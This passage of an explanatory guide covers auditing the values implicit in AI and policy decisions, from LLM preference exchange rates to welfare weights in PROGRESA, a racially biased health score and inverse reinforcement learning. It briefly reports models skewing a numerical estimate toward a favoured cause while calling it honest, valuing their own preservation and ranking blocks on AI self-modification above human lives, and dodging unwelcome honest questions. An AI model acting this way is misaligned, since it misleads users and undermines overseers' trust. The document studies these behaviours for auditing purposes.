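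Trhlik and colleagues measured exchange rates by setting the utility of "no change" to zero and dividing one outcome's utility by another's. For each pair of outcomes, they then compared the largest of the five ratios with the smallest. The largest was 2.47 times the smallest for the median pair. The smaller Llama model had the steadiest rates, with a median of 1.69, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the least steady, with a median of 3.68.

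Some of this spread is noise, since the largest of five estimates would exceed the smallest even if the context made no difference. The typical change between two contexts was about 1.55-fold. Ratios also become unstable when a utility is close to zero, which probably explains why one pair in ten shifted 22-fold or more. These are ratios of utilities, whereas the exchange rates that Mazeika and colleagues published are numbers of lives read off fitted curves, so a 2.47-fold shift in one doesn't imply the same shift in the other.

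Which tradeoffs moved most depends on the measure:

| Type of outcome | Average change in rank between two contexts | Largest ÷ smallest rate against $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 3.1 places | 1.58 |
| Human life | 2.9 | 1.84 |
| The model's own preservation | 2.7 | 2.17 |
| Power and resources for AI | 2.7 | 2.31 |
| Money | 2.1 | |
| World events | 1.4 | 2.73 |

World events kept their ranks because they include extremes such as nuclear war. An extreme outcome's utility can double without changing its rank, but its exchange rate against money also doubles. Animals and human lives rank close together, so small changes in utility reorder them. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there when the task was a school essay. It did so for two regions when the task was a video script and for none in the other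 three contexts.

### Why paraphrase checks missed this

Even after the superficial edits that Mazeika and colleagues tried, the model was still answering a questionnaire. In the country experiment, Trhlik and colleagues compared the effects of new contexts and paraphrases on Llama 3.3 70B. A new context changed the model's choices significantly in 22 of 60 comparisons, and a paraphrase did so in 3 of 30. Changing the sampling temperature did so in 8 of 150, about the rate expected by chance at their 5% significance threshold.

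The overall correlation of 0.96 comes mostly from gaps that no context reverses, such as the one between a cure for Alzheimer's disease and a debt. Among the human-life outcomes alone, the correlation between the two most different contexts averaged 0.71, and it was 0.42 for the Qwen model.

The bare question was one of the outliers, so auditors can't treat it as a midpoint among the contexts. Only the Reddit post produced larger changes in rank. On subjective questions, such as which country has better vibes, all five models ranked the richer countries of the Global North higher when asked the bare question than they did on average across contexts. An audit that relies on bare questions would therefore overstate the bias toward those countries for most of the other uses tested.

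The study does not establish whether a context changes what the model prefers or only its guess about what the reader wants. The video script even requires the model to speak as the user. Whichever explanation is right, an auditor of a deployed system sees the same effect on the output.

### Does any single set of values fit the answers?

Even within one context, two ways of asking may give different rates. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, using money so that the answers shared a unit. They described a customer to the model and asked two kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotels. For the first kind, they asked for the most the customer would pay for an item. For the second, they named two items with their prices and asked how far the second price would have to move to make the customer indifferent between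 the two.

If U(x) is the most the customer would pay for item x, an offer of x at price p is worth U(x) − p. The answer to the second question about x at price p and y at price q should then be

price change = (U(y) − q) − (U(x) − p)

In an invented example, the model puts the customer's limit at $300 for a flight that costs $250, and at $420 for one that costs $400. The first flight is $50 under the limit and the second is $20 under, so the second would have to be $30 cheaper to match the first. If the model, when asked directly for this price change, instead answers that the second flight could cost $40 more, its answers to the two kinds of question favour different flights.

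Ford and colleagues asked each of 300 questions 15 times and searched for the values of U that came closest to reproducing all the average answers. They assumed no formula for how U depends on an item's features, so a wrong formula can't explain a poor fit. All six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, failed the test. Five failed for all nine combinations of product and customer. Qwen 3.6 27B failed for only four, but its errors after fitting were among the largest, so its answers were probably noisier rather than more consistent.

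A test of exact equality can fail because of trivial differences, so the size of the errors is more informative. For flights and apartments, the typical error after the best fit was 1.6 to 6.1% of the price. For hotels it was 18.9 to 44.9%, though the hotel questions had a different structure. In 2 to 13% of the comparisons, depending on the model, answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite offers.

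These judgments concern a customer's tastes, not harms, and the prices people state also depend on how they are asked. The result still matters for an audit of harms, because two auditors could report different rates for the same model without either making a mistake. This could happen if one has the model value each injury separately and the other has it trade injuries directly.

Pooling the answers, or averaging them over contexts, can conceal such conflicts. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) reports that combined responses to moral choices formed a consistent ranking that matched no individual set of choices. For example, a model might rank x above z above y in one run and y above x above z in another. In a third run its choices might form a cycle, with x preferred to y, y to z and z to x. By majority, x beats y, y beats z and x beats z, so the pooled ranking is x, y,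 z, which the model never produced in any run.

### Values on a questionnaire and choices in a story

Many studies compare the values a model endorses in the abstract with its choices in described situations, and call the difference a gap between words and deeds. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a standard questionnaire about ten basic values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. They also turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into 15,000 multiple-choice questions, with four options that each expressed a different value. The correlation between a model's questionnaire scores and its choices averaged 0.32, compared with 0.41 for 47 people who took both tests.

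Each correlation rests on only ten values, so a correlation of 0.32 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8, and the difference between models and people means little. The ten models also made almost identical choices in the scenarios, with correlations of 0.99 or more, and agreed nearly as well with the human average. This suggests that some options were better advice than others, whatever values the chooser held. The "actions" were still answers to questions, so the study mostly tests whether preferences stay the same when the format changes.

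The measured gap between a model's stated values and its choices depends heavily on which answers the researcher allows. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) ranked 16 values for each of 24 models, once from abstract comparisons and once from choices in written dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side in both the comparisons and the dilemmas, its two rankings had a correlation of about 0.2. When it could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions, and the researchers discarded those answers, the correlation rose to about 0.7. Forcing the model to choose when it had no clear preference had added noise.

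When the models could also abstain in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. Many abstained so often that few choices remained to rank, and in those cases a correlation near zero reflects a lack of data more than a conflict between values and choices.

Games come closer to testing behaviour, because the result depends on what another player does. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment when answering dedicated preference questions than when playing. An auditor who relied on the questions would have overestimated both weights during play.

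### Better work for a preferred cause?

One might expect a model to work harder for outcomes it values. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini. They fitted utilities to each model's choices between outcomes in four areas: political policies, and lives saved, compared by country, by religion and by animal species. The utilities predicted the models' choices on held-out pairs with an average accuracy of 0.944. Some of the preferences were probably ones that no developer wanted. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the study, the models valued people from sub-Saharan Africa much more than people from Western Europe.

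Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each comparison used two copies of the same prompt, one with an outcome from the top third of that model's own ranking and one with an outcome from the bottom third. A panel of three other language models chose the better text without seeing either outcome.

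The prompts with positive controls used the same tasks and judges, to check that the test could detect a change in quality.

| Comparison | How often the first text won, without ties | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Plea for effort against no plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
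| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The interval for preferred outcomes allows an advantage of at most about 4 points over chance. The plea for effort produced an advantage of 27 points, so the judges and tasks were sensitive enough to detect differences in quality. The sponsor's plans did change the quality of the work when the cause was harmful, so the objection that a model might ignore a fictional sponsor does not hold.

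Zhou and Ackerman checked other explanations. Larger gaps in utility did not produce larger advantages. The models were capable of writing better, since a plea for effort improved on a baseline prompt, but preferred outcomes did not. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference. Even an offer to save 1,000 lives didn't lead to better work than a competition with nothing at stake.

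The conclusion that the fitted preferences do not work as incentives is well supported for the tasks and models tested, which did not include the strongest models available. The preferences could still affect other behaviour. A conscientious translator may care more about one charity than another and still translate equally well for both.

### Advice, refusals and persistence

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) found a much closer link in other kinds of behaviour. They ranked 72 entities by each of five models' preferences, then asked the models in separate conversations which of two entities a user should donate to. The correlation between the preference ranking and the ranking from the donation advice was 0.94 to 0.98. When the user wanted to divide $100,000, it was 0.80 to 0.91.

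The donation question is very similar to the preference question, so a high correlation is unsurprising. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences. The answers are still direct evidence about the advice models give, because a person who asked the donation question would receive them.

Refusals are further from the original question. Slama and colleagues counted how many attempts it took to get a usable answer, and found that it took more when the choice involved entities the models ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. The preference may not cause the refusals, since controversy around an organisation could lead to both a low rank and more refusals.

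Slama and colleagues' results for performance are closer to Zhou and Ackerman's. The models took a reading test in which each correct answer would supposedly earn money for one of the entities. Two models were more accurate for entities they preferred, but by less than one percentage point. One model showed the opposite pattern and two showed no pattern. Longer tasks with software tools showed no effect, though Slama and colleagues warn that there were too few trials to detect a small effect.

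Preferences can also affect answers when nobody has asked for a choice or a recommendation. In an experiment from *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), a user asked for an accurate estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that a donation would go to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Most models gave different estimates depending on which side led to the good cause. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and revised its assumptions until it reached 36 million, below the 40 million threshold, while its reasoning repeatedly described the estimate as honest.

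Another test asked models to pick at random between two leisure activities for a group of friends. Models tended to pick activities more often if they had said they liked them more, with correlations of 0.46 to 0.82. The correlation disappeared when the models could call a coin-flipping tool. Betley and colleagues acknowledge that some picks may reflect what a model thought best for the friends rather than what it liked.

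One of their exploratory experiments is direct evidence against the idea that preferences never affect effort. They gave models a tool that always failed, told them to use it to send money to a named recipient, and counted the attempts before each model gave up. Each model tended to try more times when it had rated a donation to the recipient more highly, with correlations of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each correlation is based on fewer than 20 recipients, so the weaker ones could be due to chance.

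Choosing a task also has consequences for a model that must then do it. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) required 20 models to do the tasks they chose, and criticised earlier research that called hypothetical choices "revealed". The models avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The fitted scores imply that they would choose an otherwise similar question over one of these about 86% of the time. More capable models had more coherent preferences, as Mazeika and colleagues had found for stated preferences. The experiment did not involve harms to other people, so it supports the method rather than any particular exchange rate.

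Preferences showed up in behaviour that depended on a single decision: which cause to recommend, whether to refuse, whether to try again, or which of several defensible assumptions to use in an estimate. They had little or no effect on prose quality or reading accuracy, which don't depend on a single decision. This distinction would reconcile most of the results, but none of these studies tested it.

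### What to report under each reading

The inconsistencies could mean that models have no stable values, and both Ford and colleagues' results and the changes in rank between contexts fit that reading. But the broad rankings held in every context, and all five models shifted in the same direction for the neutral question and the video script. Context also affects people's choices. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found that models were more than twice as likely to pick a premium product when the surrounding text suggested pleasure instead of practical use, and notes that people show a similar effect.

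A particular pair of harms may have no stable exchange rate. The auditor should say so if the estimated rate varies as much between two paraphrases of a prompt as between two contexts, or if the policy ranks the harms in opposite orders under two kinds of question. The auditor can still report how often the policy chose each harm under each prompt, and any broader ranking that held.

Values that depend on context fit the evidence on exchange rates better. The auditor should then report a rate for each context, with its uncertainty, and the range across contexts. Suppose a model treats one cyclist injury as equal to 4 occupant injuries when asked directly, 2.5 in a news article and 6 in a forum post. Reporting that the rate varies from 2.5 to 6 by task is more useful than reporting the average, which might not match any actual use. The auditor has to include the intended use among the contexts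 tested. This reading also needs a check, because a separate rate for every prompt would fit any set of choices. A rate estimated in one context should predict new choices in that context, including choices between harms the auditor left out when estimating it.

An estimated exchange rate may shift between contexts because the model's risk estimates change, not because it weighs outcomes differently. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model for its probabilities as well as its decision, then fit the losses that best explain both. An auditor who does this in each context can see whether the model gave a cyclist less weight or just assigned a crash a lower probability.

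The remaining interpretation is that values guide a model's judgments but not its effort. This fits the writing tasks and mostly fits the reading test. The repeated money transfers and the worse work for harmful causes are exceptions, so it holds at most as a tendency. An auditor who adopts this interpretation should apply the exchange rate only to outputs that are judgments, such as advice, rankings and refusals. Any claim about how well the model works for different people needs a separate test, with a positive control like the plea for effort.

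For models that act on their own, an audit also needs to compare moral judgments with behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that the gap between the two widens sharply once models work as autonomous agents. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) measures this gap by asking a model to judge a scenario as an observer, then making it the agent in the same scenario and logging what it does. The same design would suit a vision-language-action model, which can answer questions about a cyclist and also plan a path past one. If its written answers imply a rate of 1 to 1 and its planned paths imply 3 to 1, the auditor should report both rates and use the one from the planned paths to estimate injuries.

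## Inferring weights from who is given scarce help

When a system ranks people for something scarce, such as a care programme, a grant or a cash transfer, the ranking alone doesn't show whether a group ranks high because its members benefit most from the help or because the system favours them.

To separate the two, an auditor has to measure the benefits. In an invented example, a care programme has one place left, which would save Ana 2 days in hospital or Ben 6, and it picks Ana. As with the car that didn't move away from the cyclist, one choice gives only a bound. If the programme maximises weighted benefit, a day saved counts at least 3 times as much for Ana as for Ben. This ratio is a *welfare weight*, the value a decision places on a benefit to one kind of person relative to the same benefit to another. If the programme had picked Ben, equal weights would explain the choice, and so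 would a mild preference for Ana.

Giving everyone equal weight is also a value judgement. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, define social welfare as the average of people's utilities, each multiplied by a weight that a planner chooses. They point out that training a model for accuracy also maximises such an average, with each correct prediction counting equally no matter whom it concerns.

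### Recovering the weights from a ranking

*What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) extends this reasoning to thousands of people and several outcomes. It applies the method to PROGRESA, a programme that the Mexican government began in 1997. PROGRESA paid poor families about 197 pesos a month on average (roughly $20 at the time), on condition that children attended school and the family saw a doctor regularly. A poverty score ranked the households within each poor community. People wrote the formula for the score, but the method requires only the ranking, so it would work equally well on a neural network's output.

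The first step is to estimate what each household gains. Officials had randomly chosen 320 of 506 villages to start in 1998 and made the other 186 wait until 2000, so the difference between the two sets of villages measures the programme's effect. On average, the programme raised log consumption per person by 0.149, or about 16%, and reduced sick days per young child by 0.165. It had almost no effect on missed school days. Björkegren and colleagues then predicted each household's gain using a regression in which these effects vary with the household's characteristics. They checked this with a causal forest, which combines many decision trees that sort households by how much they gain, and got similar results.

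Next, they wrote down the value of helping household i, as the ranking implies it:

V_i = w_i × (1 + β₁ × C_i + β₂ × S_i + β₃ × M_i)

C, S and M are the predicted changes in log consumption, sick days and missed school days, and each β is the weight on the corresponding outcome. The 1 stands for a fixed value of giving the transfer, whatever its effects. The welfare weight w_i depends on the household's income, its size, whether it is indigenous, and the age and education of its head.

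The last step is to find the weights that best reproduce the ranking. The model treats the ranking as a series of choices, in which the top household is chosen from all the households, the second from those that remain, and so on. Each choice follows the logit model, so the chance that an unranked household comes next is proportional to exp(V_i). A computer searches for the values of w and β that make the observed order most probable.

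Without a further assumption, this search has no unique answer, because anyone could set every β to zero and attribute the whole ranking to favouritism. Björkegren and colleagues therefore assumed that some details, such as the number of men over 55 or of women aged 20 to 34, affect a household's gains but not its welfare weight. If two households match on income, size and the other characteristics in w but differ in these details, any difference in their rank must come, in the model, from a difference in gains or from chance.

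### What the Mexican programme valued

The table gives logarithms of the weights, so zero means no special treatment. The first column of figures describes the ranking without considering gains. The 2003 score is a revised formula the government adopted when it expanded the programme. The last column comes from a 2023 survey of 429 Mexican residents.

| Characteristic | Priority in the 1999 ranking | Implied weight, 1999 score (95% interval) | Implied weight, 2003 score | Residents' stated weight |
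|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | +0.606 | −0.174 (−0.225 to −0.042) | +0.062 | +0.065 |
| Income (log) | −0.237 | −0.190 (−0.234 to −0.138) | −0.072 | −0.071 |
| Each household member | +0.116 | +0.104 (0.082 to 0.118) | +0.086 | +0.015 |
| Each year of the head's age | −0.020 | −0.016 (−0.021 to −0.010) | −0.001 | +0.004 |
| Head finished middle school | −1.007 | −0.727 (−0.944 to −0.502) | −0.416 | −0.065 |

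Indigenous households ranked much higher than otherwise similar ones because they gained more, but their implied weight is lower, at exp(−0.174) = 0.84. If we ignore health and schooling, an indigenous household whose log consumption would rise by 0.15 ties with an otherwise identical household whose log consumption would rise by 0.10. The intervals allow for uncertainty in both the gains and the weights, because Björkegren and colleagues repeated the whole procedure many times, randomly emphasizing different households each time.

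The negative sign is less certain than the interval suggests. It turns positive if the method measures consumption in pesos instead of logarithms, or if the auditor sees only who was eligible and not the full ranking. The choice between pesos and logarithms is partly ethical. On a log scale, an extra peso counts twice as much for a household that consumes half as much, so the method treats some of the priority for poorer people as a larger gain rather than a larger weight. In both checks, the ranking alone still greatly exaggerates any favouritism towards indigenous households.

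VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, describes residents' values as broadly similar to the programme's, except on indigenous households. This overstates the similarity, since the survey's intervals for income and household size include zero, and residents gave the household head's education less than a tenth of the weight that the 1999 score implies.

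The weight on log consumption was 6.07 (interval 4.04 to 7.19). The weight on a missed school day was −0.48 (−1.33 to −0.03), and the weight on a sick day was indistinguishable from zero. Families decide for themselves how to spend the money, so a policy that matched their priorities would put weight only on the larger budget, which the fixed 1 already covers. Each β therefore measures how far the policy's valuation departs from the family's own, which economists call paternalism. These figures don't mean that the programme was indifferent to children's health.

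### Simulating other weights

Björkegren and colleagues also used the same equation in reverse, choosing new weights, ranking the households again, and predicting the results if the programme helped the same number of families.

| What the ranking values | Priority for indigenous households | Priority for higher income (log) | Log consumption | Sick days per child | Missed school days per child |
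|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual 1999 ranking | +0.606 | −0.237 | 4.803 | 0.645 | 0.169 |
| Estimated outcome weights, all households equal | +1.987 | −0.183 | 4.819 | 0.649 | 0.169 |
| Consumption only | +2.372 | −0.375 | 4.819 | 0.651 | 0.172 |
| Health only | −0.023 | +0.178 | 4.794 | 0.600 | 0.172 |
| Schooling only | −0.114 | +0.303 | 4.798 | 0.641 | 0.146 |

The last three rows keep the welfare weights estimated from the 1999 score. The signs of the priorities are safer to compare than their sizes, because the simulated rankings follow the equation exactly and the real one doesn't. A programme designed only to improve schooling would favour richer families, even though nobody had given them a higher weight. Average outcomes change much less than the order of the households, so an auditor who checked only the averages could miss a large change in who gets help.

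### The cost ratio in a decision threshold

Many systems produce a probability, and someone sets the level at which to act on it. Suppose a model predicts the probability p that a patient will deteriorate, and a nurse visits if p exceeds a threshold t. Let M be the cost of failing to visit a patient who needed it, and F the cost of a needless visit. Staying away has an expected cost of p × M, and visiting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. At the threshold the two are equal:

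t × M = (1 − t) × F, so M / F = (1 − t) / t

A threshold of 0.1 implies that a missed case is 9 times as bad as a needless visit. At 0.5 the ratio is 1 to 1, and at 0.02 it is 49 to 1. The harm of a missed case, M, includes only the harm that a visit would have prevented. If visits prevent half of the harm of deteriorating, a threshold of 0.1 implies that deteriorating is 18 times as bad as a needless visit.

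This ratio comes from the threshold, not the classifier. If a hospital uses one model to phone patients above 0.1 and to admit those above 0.5, it applies a ratio of 9 to 1 to calls and 1 to 1 to admissions. The two are compatible because a needless admission does more harm than a needless call. If two hospitals use the model for the same phone call, one with a threshold of 0.1 and the other with 0.25, their ratios are 9 to 1 and 3 to 1. They may disagree about the harms, or the second may have fewer nurses. An auditor who examined only the model would find no difference between the hospitals.

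The formula also requires accurate probabilities. Suppose that among patients with a predicted risk of 0.1, 10% of one group deteriorate and 20% of another. A single threshold of 0.1 then implies a ratio of 9 to 1 for the first group and 4 to 1 for the second, so a missed case in the second group counts for less than half as much as one in the first.

### A health score that predicted cost

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial score that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, including dedicated nurses and additional appointments. At the hospital they studied, the programme automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment and referred those above the 55th to their doctor, who considered whether to enrol them. Because these cut-offs were percentiles rather than probabilities,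 the cost-ratio formula doesn't apply to them directly.

The score did not use race as an input. It was trained to predict each patient's total medical cost in the following year, and it did so about equally well for Black and White patients. But Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8.

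To estimate the effect on enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The Black share of patients automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained three models on the same inputs, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

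| Label | Black patients among the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Each label is a defensible measure of who might benefit, yet the Black share nearly doubles between the first and the last. The doctors' review corrected little of this. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Drawing patients at random from those with the same scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%.

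At the automatic cut-off, a Black patient with 4.8 conditions tied with a White patient with 3.8, so the score gave each of the Black patient's conditions a weight of 3.8 / 4.8 = 0.79 relative to a White patient's. This is a weight on need, and it is a welfare weight only if the programme's benefit rises in proportion to the number of conditions. Nobody had measured that, but health systems assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would gain the most.

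The choice of inputs affects the weighting too. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, used a synthetic version of the same data and kept cost as the label. At every programme size they tried, a model without past costs and demographics found more high-need patients and enrolled more Black patients than a model with them. Past spending helps predict future spending, but it also reflects past differences in access to care. They prove that, under certain conditions, leaving out an input improves predictions of the true outcome if, with the other inputs held fixed, that input is correlated with the label and the outcome in opposite directions.

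### What changed after 2019

On 25 October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, asking it to show that its Impact Pro algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. Government Technology reported that UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had confirmed the model was highly predictive of cost. That was true, but the criticism was about the choice of cost as the target.

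The unnamed manufacturer repeated Obermeyer and colleagues' analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. With a new label that combined health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The manufacturer's readiness to test a new label suggests that it didn't intend the original weighting.

A University of Chicago group has helped health systems check their algorithms since November 2019, according to UChicago News' *New UChicago initiative aims to improve health care algorithms for underrepresented groups*. Chicago Booth's *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021) concludes that predicting the wrong target is a far more common fault than performing poorly on groups missing from the training data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) reports a method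 that identified the least biased label in the health-cost case using data from only 1,024 patients.

US law now covers such tools, under a rule published in May 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). Its section *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, forbids health providers to discriminate through these tools and requires reasonable efforts to identify any whose inputs measure race, sex, age or certain other traits. The 2019 score used age and sex, so providers would have had to identify it on those grounds, but nothing in its list of inputs would have indicated race. Providers had to comply by May 2025, though the American College of Radiology noted that the government's enforcement plans had become less clear. According to the US health department (HHS, 2026), a federal court has since ruled against the rule's gender-identity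 provisions, but its core protections remain in effect.

### When the inference fails

The allocator may be wrong about who gains, just as a driving network may misjudge a risk. An official who wrongly believed that the place would save Ana 8 days would pick her over Ben even with equal weights, and an auditor could not tell this error from favouritism using the ranking alone. In PROGRESA, officials classed households as poor by income per person, then built a scoring formula to approximate that classification. The score did not estimate gains. The implied weights therefore summarise the ranking and may not be values that anyone held.

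An auditor can mistake unseen constraints for preferences. Suppose helping Ben costs 4 times as much as helping Ana. The same money could then save 6 days for Ben or a total of 8 days for four people like Ana, so choosing Ana need not reflect favouritism. Costs did not create this problem in PROGRESA, because nearly all the households in the sample received almost the same transfer. In the hospital programme, enrolment also depended on where a patient's doctor worked and whether the patient lived in a nursing home.

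Hidden need causes a similar error. PROGRESA's score used household structure to judge poverty, and the method assumes that details of that structure affect only how much a household gains. If a household's mix of ages signals hardship that income doesn't capture, a priority given to hardship may appear in the estimates as a weight on consumption gains. Björkegren and colleagues advise auditors who doubt the assumption to fix some of the weights in advance and estimate the rest. When the researchers did this for PROGRESA, the implied weight on indigenous households was positive, though in most versions smaller than the ranking alone suggests.

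Poor estimates of the gains also distort the weights. If a trial were too crude to detect any difference in gains between households, the method would attribute the entire ranking to favouritism, and the weight on indigenous households would be +0.606 instead of −0.174. Björkegren and colleagues tested for a milder version of this problem with a standard correction for measurement error, and their estimates barely changed.

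An auditor of a learned system can easily get rankings by submitting invented applicants, including pairs that differ in one trait. In Björkegren and colleagues' simulations, more rankings made the weights considerably more precise, but only when the sample used to estimate the gains was large enough. Those estimates have to come from a trial or a careful observational study. Without one, the auditor can report the weight under several assumptions about the gains. If each chronic condition brought a Black patient 1.25 times as much benefit from the hospital programme as it brought a White patient, the implied welfare weight would be 0.63 instead of 0.79. If it brought 0.8 times as much, the weight would be 0.99, and the score would treat equal benefits to Black and White patients almost equally.

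## Inferring a reward function from behaviour

Methods based on paired questions and rankings treat each choice on its own. But a driving policy chooses several times a second, and each choice changes the situations that follow. For example, a car that slows early may never have to brake hard. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) accounts for these later consequences. It searches for a reward function that would explain a policy's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning searches for a policy that scores highly on a given reward function.

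### From trajectories to a ratio

The data for IRL are *trajectories*, records of the states a system passed through and the action it took in each. The auditor adds a model of the environment, which gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a *discount factor* γ, a number slightly below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. For any candidate reward function, the auditor can then compute Q*(s, a), the expected sum of discounted rewards if the system takes action a in state s and makes the best possible choices afterwards.

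The auditor also has to assume how the system turns these values into actions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the three most common assumptions. One is that the system always takes an action with the highest Q*. Another, *Boltzmann rationality*, allows mistakes but makes costly ones rarer:

P(a in state s) = exp(β × Q*(s, a)) / sum of exp(β × Q*(s, a′)) over all actions a′

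This is the logit random utility model with Q* as the utility. When β is near zero, the choices are almost random, and when it is large, the system nearly always picks the best action. The third assumption, maximal causal entropy, leads to a similar formula, but the system also gets a bonus for keeping its actions unpredictable. Under any of the three assumptions, a computer searches for the reward function that best explains the recorded actions.

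To read a tradeoff from the result, the auditor can write the reward as a weighted sum of harms:

R = −w_P × (collisions with pedestrians) − w_R × (rear-end collisions)

The ratio w_P / w_R is then the exchange rate. In an example with invented numbers, a car meets two situations many times. Each involves a single decision, so Q* is the expected reward.

| Chance of hitting the pedestrian if the car drives on | Chance of a rear-end collision if it brakes | How often it brakes |
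|---|---|---|
| 4% | 10% | 73% |
| 2% | 20% | 27% |

Under Boltzmann rationality, the log-odds of braking equal β times the difference between the two weighted risks. Braking rates of 73% and 27% correspond to log-odds of 1 and −1, so

0.04 × βw_P − 0.10 × βw_R = 1

0.02 × βw_P − 0.20 × βw_R = −1

The solution is βw_P = 50 and βw_R = 10. The auditor can't separate β from the weights, but β cancels in the ratio of w_P to w_R, which is 5 to 1.

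The car's inconsistency lets the auditor estimate the ratio more precisely. If a car with the same weights never made mistakes, it would always brake in the first situation and never in the second, so the auditor would learn only that the ratio lies between 2.5 and 10. The extra precision depends on the mistakes following the assumed formula.

### Different rewards, same policy

The example allowed only two terms in the reward function. Without that restriction, many other reward functions fit the same behaviour, and more data would not rule them out. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out exactly which ones in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, by listing the changes to a reward function that leave the behaviour unchanged.

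| Change to the reward function | Does it disturb the ratio of harms? |
|---|---|
| *Scaling*: multiply every reward by the same positive number | No |
| *Potential shaping*: add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to s′, where Φ gives each state any number | Yes, if the auditor reads single coefficients |
| *Redistribution*: move reward between the possible results of an action, keeping the expected reward the same | Yes |
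| *Masking*: change the reward for events the system can never reach | Yes, if one of the harms occurs only in those events |
| *Optimality-preserving change*: alter anything, as long as the best actions in every state stay the best | Yes |

A Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward function only up to potential shaping and redistribution. An auditor who sees only the policy's trajectories also can't rule out masking, and one who doesn't know the noise level can't rule out scaling. An always-optimal policy narrows down the reward function least, because it is consistent with any change to the reward that preserves optimality.

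Potential shaping can change the coefficient on a collision. Suppose the true reward is −3 for hitting a cyclist and −1 for a rear-end collision, and discounting is negligible. Shaping could subtract 2 whenever the car comes close to a cyclist and add 2 whenever it stops being close, whether it gets past or hits them. These changes cancel over every trip, so the best way to drive stays the same. But the reward for hitting the cyclist is now −3 + 2 = −1, and an auditor who compared the two collision coefficients would report 1 to 1 instead of 3 to 1. Comparing total rewards for whole trips that start from the same state avoids this error.

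Redistributing reward among an action's possible outcomes can turn the penalty for a harm into a reward without changing the action's expected reward. Suppose driving on brings a 4% chance of hitting a pedestrian. A reward of −100 for a collision and 0 for a miss gives an expected reward of −4, as does a reward of +50 for a collision and −6.25 for a miss. A policy that depends only on expected reward is the same under both reward functions.

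Skalse and colleagues point out that such ambiguity is often harmless. An engineer who wants a good policy for the same environment can usually use any of these reward functions, but an auditor wants the coefficients and so has to add an assumption, such as that only injuries carry a penalty and that each kind has the same penalty everywhere. This assumption excludes both examples above, but it may be false. Some of the rewards that Knox and colleagues examined rewarded the car for staying near the centre of its lane. If the auditor leaves that term out, the estimated weights on injuries will also reflect its effect on the driving.

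Errors in the other assumptions matter to different degrees. According to Skalse and Abate, an auditor who assumes the wrong noise level in the Boltzmann formula gets the right reward function on the wrong scale, so the ratio is still correct. An error in the discount factor is more serious. Suppose a car decides ten times a second, a rear-end collision would happen at once, and a collision with the pedestrian would happen two seconds later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the later collision counts for 0.99^20, or 82%, of its full weight. An auditor who assumes 0.95 would calculate 36%, and would infer a ratio of 11.4 from driving that came from a ratio of 5. A network trained by imitation doesn't have a discount factor for the auditor to look up.

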